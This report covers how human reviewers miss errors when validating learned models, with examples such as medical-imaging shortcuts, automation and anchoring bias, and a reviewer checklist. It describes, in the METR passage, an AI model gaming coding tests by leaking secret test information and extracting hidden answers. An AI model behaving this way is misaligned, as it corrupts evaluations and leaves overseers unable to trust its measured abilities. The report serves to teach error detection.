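# How human reviewers miss errors in learned models during verification and validation, and what reduces the misses

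## What human reviewers check when a learned model is verified and validated

Before engineers accept a system for use, they verify that it meets its stated requirements and validate that it does what its users need in the conditions where it will be used. Both checks apply to learned models, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that programmers wrote, such as a classifier that marks chest radiographs for pneumonia or the part of a self-driving car that recognises road signs. Software does much of the checking, but at some point a human reviewer looks at the model, its outputs or the evidence about it and decides whether to accept it.

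Reviewers sometimes approve models and outputs that are wrong. Some expect the model to work and take whatever they see as evidence that it does. Others have never seen how a learned model fails, so they do not look where the errors are.

### "Validation" has two meanings

In NASA's guidance on systems engineering, verification is proof that a product meets each "shall" statement in its requirements, and validation is proof that it achieves its intended purpose in the intended environment. Engineers may use the same methods for both, such as tests and inspections, but validation starts from the description of how people will operate the product and requires realistic conditions and typical users.

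A learned model can pass verification but fail validation. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, so many archived radiographs labeled "pneumothorax" show a drain. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warned that a model could learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. Such a model might meet every accuracy requirement on archived images but be useless in an emergency department, where nobody has inserted a drain yet.

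Measurements support this worry. Models are usually scored by AUC (also written AUROC), the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier result by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, whose pneumothorax model reached 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own tests of MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical reports together, the gap was much smaller, with 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on images without.

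Machine learning developers also use the word "validation" in a different sense, to mean the frequent scoring of a model during training, which the development team uses to adjust the training (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, 2019). To avoid confusion, a non-binding draft guidance from FDA, the US medical device regulator, tells manufacturers not to use "validation" for training and tuning, and keeps the term "test data" for data used in verification and validation (*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, 2025). A reviewer who reads that a developer "validated the model on 10,000 images" should find out which sense the developer meant. If it was the developer's sense, the images helped to shape the model and are not independent evidence about it.

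### Why the usual practice breaks down

Pullum points out in *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element* that the definitions of verification and validation still apply to learned models. The methods are harder to apply. With conventional software, a reviewer can find the code that implements a requirement and test whether the code meets it.

For a learned model, part of the requirement exists only as examples. Engineers can write down that a car must recognise British road signs, but not what every sign looks like in rain or half behind a branch, so they collect labelled pictures. Ashmore and colleagues conclude that the data encode the requirements. A gap in the pictures is therefore a gap in the requirements, even though nobody decided on it or signed it off. *SoK* (2026), a study of product evaluation under the Common Criteria, a certification scheme for IT security,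 contrasts this with ordinary practice, where a claim is a list of items, such as protocol versions and key sizes, that the tester checks one at a time. It is still an open question what a requirement for a classifier should assert. In a survey that Pullum summarises, engineers who build such systems reported the same difficulty. One of their main complaints was the lack of an "oracle", a reliable way to say what the right output is for a given input.

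Reviewers learn little about a learned model's behaviour from reading its code. According to *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2025), traditional validation assumes that people can trace outputs to human-written source code. But the behaviour of Zech and colleagues' pneumonia model depended on 6,963,081 parameters set during training. A reviewer could read the whole program and find a bug in how it loads images, but would not find what the model responds to. Retraining can also change the behaviour without changing the code. Reviewers outside the developing company often have even less information, since many models are proprietary and the company may share only its own documents and performance figures.

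The third difficulty is that a model can be right on a test set for the wrong reason. Zech and colleagues trained models to detect pneumonia on radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A model trained on both reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two sites combined, but 0.815 on images from Indiana, which had contributed no training data. It also scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone, so a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the two hospitals apart. Ranking the images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Because 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and 80% of the other images came from NIH, ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image correctly orders most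 pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without.

They then varied the imbalance on purpose. Each training set held 10,000 patients from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When the rate was equal at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia came from Mount Sinai, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but a reviewer who saw only the internal score would have preferred the model that did worse on the Indiana images.

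A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task, such as the hospital's identity. More testing on data from the same source does not expose it. Keevers (2019) argues in *Cross-validation is Insufficient for Model Validation* that the standard method of holding back part of the data for testing relies on the assumption that future cases come from the same source as past ones, and cannot detect when that assumption is false. His example is Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza outbreaks well for several years and then suddenly got their timing and intensity wrong.

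### What people review

Reviewers check four kinds of material. The most familiar is a single output, such as a diagnosis, an answer or a piece of generated code. The reviewer compares it with the input and with their own knowledge of the subject.

Reviewers also need to check the test data and reference answers, because every score depends on them. A reference answer, which the scorer treats as correct, may be wrong or may mean different things in different places. NIH's labels came from software that searched the text of radiology reports. Zech and colleagues trained their own software to label Mount Sinai's images from reports, and it counted an image as positive if the radiologist had explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than NIH's. Pedersen and colleagues looked at images by hand and found a greyed-out picture in one public chest X-ray collection and a skull,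 labelled with lung diseases, in another. Three of five images that they inspected were labelled "no drain" although a drain was visible. They chose these images because they stood out, so the error rate can't be estimated from them, but anyone who used those labels to test whether a model relies on drains would have started from bad data. Better labelling cannot settle the right answer when experts dispute it, as they do when the definition of a disease changes. In such cases, Keevers regards test accuracy as a check of consistency, not correctness.

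The third kind of material reviewers check is explanations of the model's behaviour, which include heat maps over an image, lists of influential words, and accounts of what some internal part of the network does. These can suggest that a model relies on a feature without establishing that it does. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an image model's attention heads, components that weight some regions of a picture over others. In 123 of 200 chest X-rays, one head gave more weight to the corner where hospitals stamp text than to the lungs. But when they switched that head off in a classifier built for diagnosis, the answer changed in 5% of the images, and no more often in images with the corner pattern than in the rest. Switching off three heads raised the figure to 10%, again with no difference between the groups. Muhumuza and Kalenzi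 infer that other parts of the network carry the same signal, but their result fits equally well with diagnoses that never depended on the text. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that a model's internal representation may contain information about the hospital without the model relying on it.

Finally, reviewers check the assurance case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. They may never see a radiograph. They judge whether the evidence supports the claim, which includes checking whether the tests used the version that the hospital will install. In its draft guidance, FDA asks manufacturers to describe the intended users, the place of use and how the output enters clinical work. Reviewers can compare the test conditions with this description.

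### Judging an output and judging a model

Judging whether one output is right is a separate job from judging whether a model is fit for release. Checking an output takes knowledge of the subject, so a radiologist can say whether an image marked "pneumonia" is labelled correctly without knowing how the model works. To decide whether the model is fit for release, reviewers have to make a judgement about cases nobody has looked at. They must consider which inputs the testers tried, how closely these resemble the inputs in real use, and how much harm an error would do there.

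Judging whether an output is correct and deciding whether to release a model are separate judgements, and neither settles the other. A model can give a thousand correct outputs at one hospital and still fail at the next. No learned model is right every time, so one wrong output is not in itself a reason to reject a model. An experiment can also prove less about release decisions, because a reviewer who judges 100 outputs gives the experimenter 100 results, while one who decides whether to release a model gives only one. A measure that helps reviewers spot wrong outputs may not improve their release decisions, so its effect on those decisions needs a separate test.

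### The four possible outcomes

Whatever the item under review is, it is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Item is wrong | Miss | Detection |
| Item is correct | Correct approval | False alarm |

The detection rate is the share of wrong items that the reviewer flags, which equals one minus the miss rate. Suppose a reviewer checks 200 outputs, of which 20 are wrong, and flags 14 of the wrong outputs and 9 of the 180 correct ones. The detection rate is 70%, the miss rate is 30% and the false alarm rate is 5%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer when errors are rare. This reviewer judged 185 of the 200 outputs correctly, or 92.5%, but a person who approved everything unread would have scored 90% and detected no errors.

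In a real review nobody knows that there are 20 wrong items, so nobody can work out the rate. Experimenters and some people who run reviews therefore put known errors, called planted errors, into the material and count how many of them the reviewer finds.

Plausible errors matter most. A plausible error is a wrong output, or a wrong reason for a right output, that looks correct to a competent reviewer. It is easy to overlook that the definition includes wrong reasons, which cover everything Zech and colleagues found about hospitals.

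Anyone who compares published figures has to check what each study counts as a positive result, because papers name misses differently. Approving something wrong is a "false positive" in papers that count an approval as the positive result, and a "false negative" in those that count a flag as the positive result. "False positive" can also refer to the model's own error, such as when a pneumonia classifier marks a healthy patient as ill.

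### An invented case: the hospital tag

Suppose a company trains a pneumonia classifier on radiographs from a referral hospital, which treats very sick patients, and from an outpatient clinic. The hospital's scanner prints a small code in the corner of each image, while the clinic's scanner prints nothing. The classifier learns to rely only on the code, and outputs "pneumonia" if it is present and "no pneumonia" otherwise.

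The test set has 500 new images from the referral hospital, where 400 of the patients have pneumonia, and 500 from the clinic, where 20 do. The classifier ignores the lungs and labels every hospital image as pneumonia and every clinic image as healthy. It is right about 400 hospital patients and 480 clinic patients, so its accuracy is 88%, which meets the requirement of 85%.

The first reviewer expects the model to succeed because her department asked for it and the developers are good, so she reads the 88% as confirmation. To be thorough, she opens thirty images that the model marked as pneumonia and finds pneumonia in twenty-four. The other six look to her like hard cases that a tired doctor might also get wrong. She judges all thirty outputs correctly, but she makes a mistake in choosing which images to check. She examines only cases where she hopes to see the model succeed, and they all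 come from the referral hospital.

The second reviewer is careful and has no stake in the result. He recomputes the accuracy, confirms that no patient appears in both the training and the test data, reads the source code, and asks a radiologist to check a sample of the reference answers. He finds no errors. He has seen the code printed in the corner of hundreds of images, but he has never seen a model rely on a shortcut, and it does not occur to him that the model could base a diagnosis on it. Experienced people overlook such things too. Zech and colleagues found that a model could tell Mount Sinai's emergency department from its wards with 100% accuracy, and only later, when they looked through the images by hand, did they learn that the emergency department's files had inverted colours and distinctive text.

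Both reviewers approve the model. Each has committed one miss, at the level of the model, without misjudging a single output.

Sorting the test results by hospital would have taken a few minutes and shown "pneumonia" for all 500 images from one site and for none from the other. Covering the code and running the images again would also have revealed the problem. Whether testing at a third hospital, the usual advice, reveals it depends on the score used. If that hospital prints no code and 50 of its 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the classifier outputs "no pneumonia" for everyone. It misses all 50, yet its accuracy rises to 95%.

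Real shortcuts are often harder to find than this one. When Zech and colleagues trained a model to recognise which hospital an image came from, most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so covering a corner would have removed only part of the signal. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that some of the cues networks exploit are not obvious to people. An instruction to be more sceptical might have helped the first reviewer but would have done little for the second, who was already sceptical and needed to know what to question.

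## Teaching reviewers how learned models fail

Five minutes of teaching about shortcuts would have helped the careful reviewer in the hospital-tag case. Six kinds of failure are worth explaining to every reviewer before a review starts, along with why each one looks right and a check that exposes it.

### Six failures and how to expose them

Shortcuts, such as the printed code in that case, arise because training strengthens whatever predicts the label, and a code is easier to pick up than a faint shadow on a lung. The test score looks good because the test images carry the same code. A reviewer can expose a shortcut by changing only the suspected feature, either covering it or pasting it onto images where it does not belong, and checking whether the model's predictions change. A developer interviewed for *Faulty or Ready?* (Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues, 2023) would do this with pictures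 of kitchens. If the kitchens the model recognised all looked white, the developer would mask everything that wasn't white. If the model then became more confident, it would probably be relying on colour.

Some failures affect only one subgroup and don't show in the average score. Balayn and colleagues describe models for telling benign moles from malignant ones that performed well in development but were inaccurate on dark skin because the data was biased. Reviewers can look for such failures by scoring each group separately and checking how many cases it contains, since a score from five patients is almost no evidence of how well the model performs for that group. This works only if the data records which group each case belongs to.

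Two models can also have the same test score and behave differently in use. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 photographs of moles, 50 of them on dark skin. Model A is right on 902 of the 950 light-skin photographs and 48 of the 50 dark-skin photographs. Model B is right on 930 and 20. Both score 95%, but in a clinic where half the patients have dark skin, A would stay at about 95% and B would drop to 69%. Two runs of one training program on the same data can produce models like A and B, because training usually starts from random settings and many different settings fit the same examples about equally well. Reviewers can easily check for such differences by running both models on unlabelled inputs from the place of use and looking at the cases where they disagree. If each input has one right answer, at least one model is wrong in each of those cases.

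A model that treats every group alike can still fail when conditions change. A model trained on bright, professional photographs of rooms may fail on pictures that a blind person takes with a phone. Reviewers can't see this in the test score if the test photographs came from the same websites as the training photographs. A language model may fail when only the wording changes. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) compared models' answers about moral scenarios with people's answers, and found that the two no longer matched consistently once the scenarios were reworded. The models included GPT-4o-mini and others that are now old, but the check is still useful. Reviewers can darken the pictures or rephrase the questions, score the model again, and collect some inputs from the real setting.

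Language models also generate made-up facts, quotations and court cases, usually called hallucinations. The model generates text that is likely to follow the prompt, so a citation can have the right form even if nobody wrote the work. Reading more attentively doesn't help much. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review experiments and point out that correct and fabricated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. The reviewer has to open each source and find the passage that supports the claim. Courts in several jurisdictions have punished lawyers for filing invented citations, treating the filings as a professional failure to check rather than an excusable fault of the tool. Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when the answers cite sources, because checking becomes easier. An explanation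 without sources can make people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

The sixth failure is a program that passes its tests without solving the task. If success means passing the tests, a model can succeed by finding the expected answers instead of working them out. The output looks right to reviewers because they normally rely on passed tests as evidence.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task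 the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up, and the result depended on what it did with those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
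|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The model is the same in every row, yet the highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR regards none of them as robust. Leaving the cheating runs out was not neutral, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. Even the 11.3-hour estimate could still be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as a success in all three rows.

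A reviewer given a pass rate should therefore ask how many of the passing runs someone read and how the scorer treated suspicious runs. The reviewer can check a single program directly by reading it and running it on new tests that the model could not access.

### Why one success misleads people

People judge learned models the way they routinely judge each other, by assuming that success at a hard task implies success at an easier one. Someone who can do calculus, for example, can presumably do long division. This inference is usually right about people but much less safe for learned models.

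Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 18,972 examples of this inference for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and literature. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that did. They then trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict people's revisions, and used its predictions in place of people's to score eight language models.

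The score rises when the simulated user correctly predicts which questions the model will get right. For a user who would rely on any answer with a better than 50% chance of being right, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who requires a 99% chance, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, a far smaller model, scored highest, at 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence. But the gap at 99% is small, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and simulated beliefs about models that are now out of date.

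The same figures are more useful to a reviewer as a measure of how much the simulated users trusted a model on questions it gets wrong. At the 99% level, those questions carry almost all the weight, so scores near 0.38 or 0.39 mean that the users gave them roughly a 60% chance of a right answer, whichever model they were judging.

Their theoretical argument, which does not depend on any particular model, is that a better test score does not guarantee fewer errors once people choose what to use the model for. For example, one model might be able to do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard problem may conclude that it "can do maths" and give it single-variable problems too, and it then makes more errors in use than the weaker model.

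Other experiments, which used real participants' judgements, support the same conclusion. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, against 67% for people, and its errors were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. The 911 participants who predicted its answers still lowered their estimates as problems got harder for humans, though only about half as steeply as the 222 who predicted a person's answers. They seem to have known that ChatGPT differed from people but underestimated how much. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI model's. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

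In the most recent test, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used what looked like a single AI system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The researchers had scripted its answers to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time respectively. When participants finished one task believing the system was 10 points more accurate, they started the next believing it was 3 to 4 points more accurate. The researchers treat any carry-over as an error. That seems too strict, since a system's record on one task can be weak evidence about its general quality. In this experiment, though, the record on one task was not a useful guide to the next. For example, someone who moved from pictures to grammar went from the system's best task to its worst.

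People also forgive errors that a person might have made. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real answers from a parenting chatbot that had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some reflected misunderstandings a person might have, and others were bizarre. Parents who saw the bizarre answers lost more confidence in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable-looking answers. This tendency is a problem in reviewers because plausible errors are already easier to miss. The first reviewer in the hospital-tag case excused six errors in this way.

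Reviewers can't rely on a model's own predictions of where it will fail. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that language models overestimate their ability to solve tasks and stay overconfident as they work through multi-step tasks.

### What developers look for

Practitioners do not reliably learn the catalogue of failures from professional experience. Balayn and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners, each with at least three years in industry or public organisations, about an unfinished project. An intern had trained a model to recognise rooms for blind people, using pictures from a web search. The practitioners saw the model's accuracy, a table showing which rooms it mistook for which others, and some sample pictures, then explained how they would decide whether to release it.

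The researchers had planted faults in this material. For example, every living room in the training pictures had a television, and the brief hinted heavily that glossy web pictures differ from what users' cameras would produce. Only two practitioners worried about natural changes such as poorer light. Several dismissed the issue, saying they would collect representative data anyway. Six mentioned that the model could be confidently wrong on some inputs. Of the 14 with moderate or extensive experience in computer vision, about three quarters discussed searching for hidden failures only after the interviewer prompted them.

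Several practitioners saw no need to examine how a model reached correct answers. One said of heat maps, "If something hits 99.9% accuracy, I don't look at the saliency maps anymore." Others argued that a model may use an irrelevant feature as long as its answers are right, a view that excludes half of what counts as a plausible error. The most experienced practitioners tended to start with the model's design and the statistics of the data and look at the pictures last, although Zech and colleagues found their inverted colours by looking at the pictures.

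When practitioners suspected a cause, they mostly retrained the model and checked whether the score improved. Only three described testing that cause directly, for instance by masking part of a picture. Retraining can raise a score without showing that the suspected cause was the real one.

The interviews lasted about an hour and concerned an imaginary job, and the researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts, so the counts are not estimates for the profession. People may also be more thorough at work than in an interview. Still, most practitioners did not bring up the changed conditions, even though they had been given hints.

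### Does telling reviewers about failures help?

A general warning that a model can make mistakes does little to change how much people rely on it. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who saw no notice. In another study, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general, but no less influenced by particular false claims.

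The evidence for giving reviewers more specific information is better, though weaker than its reputation. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) recruited 225 online workers and kept 209 after excluding those who failed an attention check or scored below 10%. Each worker did one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI system's answers, and some also saw a description of the system's weakness whenever it applied, such as a note that the system was only 20% accurate on that type of item. The AI's answers were simulated. Each person judged 30 items, including 20 ordinary ones, of which the AI got one wrong. The other ten came from two groups of five on which the AI performed poorly, getting three wrong in one group and four in the other.

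People who saw the descriptions were more accurate than people who worked alone, by 6 to 22 percentage points on hotel reviews and 0 to 16 points on birds (95% confidence intervals). On satellite images there was no significant difference, probably because people already scored about 90% without help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between people who saw the AI's answers with descriptions and people who saw them without. This is the comparison a review leader needs when deciding whether to hand out such descriptions. Blanchard and colleagues overstate the experiment's results when they summarise it as an improvement across three domains.

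The descriptions helped people catch errors in one of the six weak groups, two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer did worse on these birds than people who worked alone, and adding the description removed that harm. In the hotel reviews, the descriptions made no significant difference. One weak group was reviews with more than three exclamation marks, where the AI was wrong so often that a participant who reversed its answer every time would have been right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants did not know whether to overrule the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. A description should therefore come with an instruction, such as "send these back" or "get a second opinion".

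The experimental task was also easier than most reviews. The warning appeared only on the items it concerned, so participants didn't have to remember a list or recognise when an entry applied. With about 23 people in each condition, the experiment could have been too small to detect moderate effects. The participants were not specialists, and a radiologist might make better use of a description, or need it less.

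Reviewers can also learn from examples. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that a method by Mozannar and colleagues, which picks examples from around a model's failures, could fill gaps that written descriptions leave. But people learn slowly from examples alone. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, participants saw the right answer after every trial, yet they changed their beliefs about the AI only about half as much as the evidence justified.

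Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 participants choose, over 60 rounds, whether to assign a mathematics problem to a person or to an AI system. After each round, participants saw whether their choice got the problem right. People did better on the easy problems (78% against 66%) and the AI did better on the hard ones (66% against 23%), so the best policy was to use the AI only for hard problems. When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both kinds. When the researchers presented it as a plain "black box", 15% did, and the share who found the best policy rose from 55% to 73%. None of the participants were reviewing a model for release, but a name and a chatty interface are easy to leave out of review material.

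Together, the results favour teaching reviewers with a few examples, stating the rule alongside each one, over showing them many cases and leaving them to work out the rule themselves. This is an inference from related experiments, none of which compared the two methods for reviewers who approve or reject models.

### When a list hides new failures

A list of known failures can also make reviewers less careful about everything else. Cabrera and colleagues report that people who saw descriptions of an AI's failures relied on it more for items that had no description, apparently because its errors seemed confined to known groups. This was harmless in their experiment because the AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items, but in a real review nobody knows how many errors lie outside the list.

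The danger is greatest when the list comes from an earlier version of the model or from another site, and when reviewers take the absence of a warning to mean that an item is safe. The wording of a description also affects how many errors it covers. "Confuses these two woodpeckers" covers one pair of birds, while "confuses closely related species" also covers the wrens. One participant who had no descriptions worked out the broader rule, writing that the AI was good at the main class of bird but "might get the sub class incorrect".

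A sensible precaution is to have reviewers search and write down their suspicions before they see the list. They should then spend some of the remaining time checking randomly chosen items that the list doesn't cover and searching for inputs that make the model fail.

### A one-page briefing for the review leader

Before anyone sees a score, the person running the review should write down who will use the system, where, and on what inputs, and ask the developers how the test data differ from those conditions. Each reviewer should also get one worked example of every failure in the table before seeing scores, with the general rule stated beside it. All review material should call the system "the model", without a name or persona.

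In the first part of the review, reviewers work without the table. They look at raw inputs and outputs, including correct outputs and some items picked at random. Each reviewer privately notes what could be wrong and what result would confirm it.

**Second part, with the table.**

| Failure | Question to ask | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | What else in the input gives the answer away? | Remove it, add it elsewhere, run again |
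| Weak subgroup | Who or what is rare in the test data? | Split the score and show the counts |
| Changed conditions | What will look different in use? | Test on inputs from the real setting |
| Equal scores | Where do the candidate models disagree? | Have a specialist judge those cases |
| Fabrication | Does the source exist and support the claim? | Open it and find the passage |
| Passing without solving | Did anyone read the passing runs? | Read a sample, use new tests, ask how cheating was scored |

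**Rules for judging.**

- Record an error that a person might have made in the same way as a bizarre one.
- A success counts as evidence only for inputs of the same kind.
- Test a suspected cause directly before accepting a retrained model as the cure.
- Tell reviewers what to do when an entry applies: reject, escalate or test further.
- An item that matches no entry has not been cleared.

Afterwards, reviewers should add new failures to the table as general rules, with the date and the model version. They should check the table again whenever the model, the data or the place of use changes.

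## Recognising the biases that let plausible errors pass

Reviewers who know all six failures can still approve errors because of biases in how they choose and weigh evidence. These biases leave traces in the review record, which usually includes a log of tests, the reviewers' notes, the time they spent and the reasons they gave. Anyone judging whether a review was adequate can look for these traces, although a trace is only a reason to investigate further.

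Researchers have measured these biases mainly in students, online workers and ordinary users, and sometimes in radiologists and software developers. The participants were not professional validators deciding whether to accept a learned model, so the percentages may not apply to them.

### Confirmation bias

People show confirmation bias when they seek and interpret evidence in ways that favour what they already believe. The first reviewer in the hospital-tag case did both when she opened only images the model had marked as pneumonia and then excused the six errors she found.

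*On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960) reports an experiment by the psychologist Peter Wason on how people seek evidence. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. A typical student guessed "even numbers that go up by two" and proposed sets that fitted the guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Wason said yes each time, but his rule was any three numbers in increasing order, so these sets fitted both rules. Proposing 1, 2, 3 would have refuted the guess, because Wason would have said yes to that too. Only six students named the right rule at their first attempt.

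Reviewers make the same mistake when they test a model only on cases they expect it to pass. Someone who believes that a classifier recognises pneumonia picks clear cases of pneumonia, but a classifier that relies on the hospital's printed code gets those right too. A healthy patient from the referral hospital is a better test, because a classifier that relies on the code would predict pneumonia, while one that recognises the disease would not. Many of the practitioners Balayn and colleagues interviewed made a similar mistake by retraining a model instead of testing the suspected cause.

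The clearest sign of confirmation bias in a review record is a test log in which every test passed and nobody had written down beforehand what would count as a failure. Another sign is notes in which the reviewer excuses each error ("blurred image", "borderline case") but never asks whether a correct output was right for the wrong reason.

### Automation bias

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. It develops easily because a good system is usually right. Each correct suggestion makes the next check seem less necessary, and skipping it saves time.

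Dratsch and colleagues measured the effect on radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image appeared beside a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

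| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of those mammograms. When the suggestion was right, the three groups scored almost the same. Assessing these radiologists only on cases the AI got right would therefore not have shown which of them could catch its errors.

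The table compares different mammograms, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done on the same images without help. Some of the gap could come from harder images. Cabrera and colleagues' experiment with online workers included people working alone, who did better on the two similar woodpeckers than those who saw the AI's answer.

Automation bias shows in how often a reviewer agrees with the model when the model is wrong, which the person running the review can measure only on cases with known answers. A high overall rate of agreement is not in itself a sign of bias, since a good model is usually right. Weaker signs of bias are notes that repeat the model's wording and approvals made in less time than it takes to read the input.

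### Anchoring on the model's answer

Anchoring happens when the first value or answer people see pulls their later judgement towards it. Tversky and Kahneman gave the best-known demonstration in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, although participants had no reason to think the number was relevant.

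Anchoring, unlike automation bias, doesn't depend on trust, so it can affect a reviewer who distrusts the model and feels safe from its influence. If she sees the model's severity score of 80 before forming her own view, she might correct it to 70 and consider herself strict, when she would have given 40 on her own.

An experiment on software developers bears on which of the two biases is at work. Code review platforms such as GitHub let people propose a code change that the reviewer can accept with one click. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 participants to review code that included such a proposal. The surrounding code was simple or complex, the proposal was correct or incorrect, and a label attributed the proposal to a person or an AI system. Each participant saw one combination.

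Singh and colleagues expected both the complexity of the code and the label naming a proposal's author to affect how much reviewers relied on the proposal. Participants accepted incorrect proposals significantly more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect, either on its own or in combination with complexity. If deference to machines had been the main cause of the misses, the AI label should have increased them. The pattern is closer to anchoring, in which a suggestion pulls people towards it whoever they think wrote it.

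The experiment doesn't settle the question, because a result without statistical support doesn't prove that the label has no effect. Errors may also be harder to find in complex code, so participants could have missed more of them without any bias. Under either explanation, complex items need more review time, and approvals of them deserve more doubt.

A risk of anchoring can be identified from the review record if it includes the order of events. If reviewers saw the model's answer before writing down their own, their agreement with it is not independent evidence that the answer is right. Another sign of possible anchoring is that all the corrections stay close to the model's value.

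### Fluency, length and citations

A clear and detailed explanation from a person is often a sign of knowledge, because it is hard to give one without understanding the subject. Fluency is a much less reliable sign of knowledge in a language model. Reviewers are most likely to rely on fluency when checking the content would take a long time.

Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. Participants read language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with the models' explanations, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the models' default explanations. Longer explanations also made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. The participants were judging answers as users would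 and were not validating a system.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) examines this more closely through reviewers' notes. Three members of the research team judged four chatbots' answers in three rounds, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. They recorded scores and comments in the first two rounds and reported errors in the third.

The evaluators tended to reward longer answers and those with more references. One complained that a clear and complete answer was not fully justified because it was "too brief". They gave some answers good scores for credibility despite poor references or broken links, and commented negatively on others whose references were sound. They also disagreed about the relevance of one answer about a train journey, giving it the lowest, the middle and the highest score.

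In the last round, the researchers asked about things that did not exist. One question was about changes to a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education". Google's Gemini answered that there was no such charter, but then listed changes anyway, taking them from other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported the problem, even though they were academics in communication technology and knew the purpose of the study.

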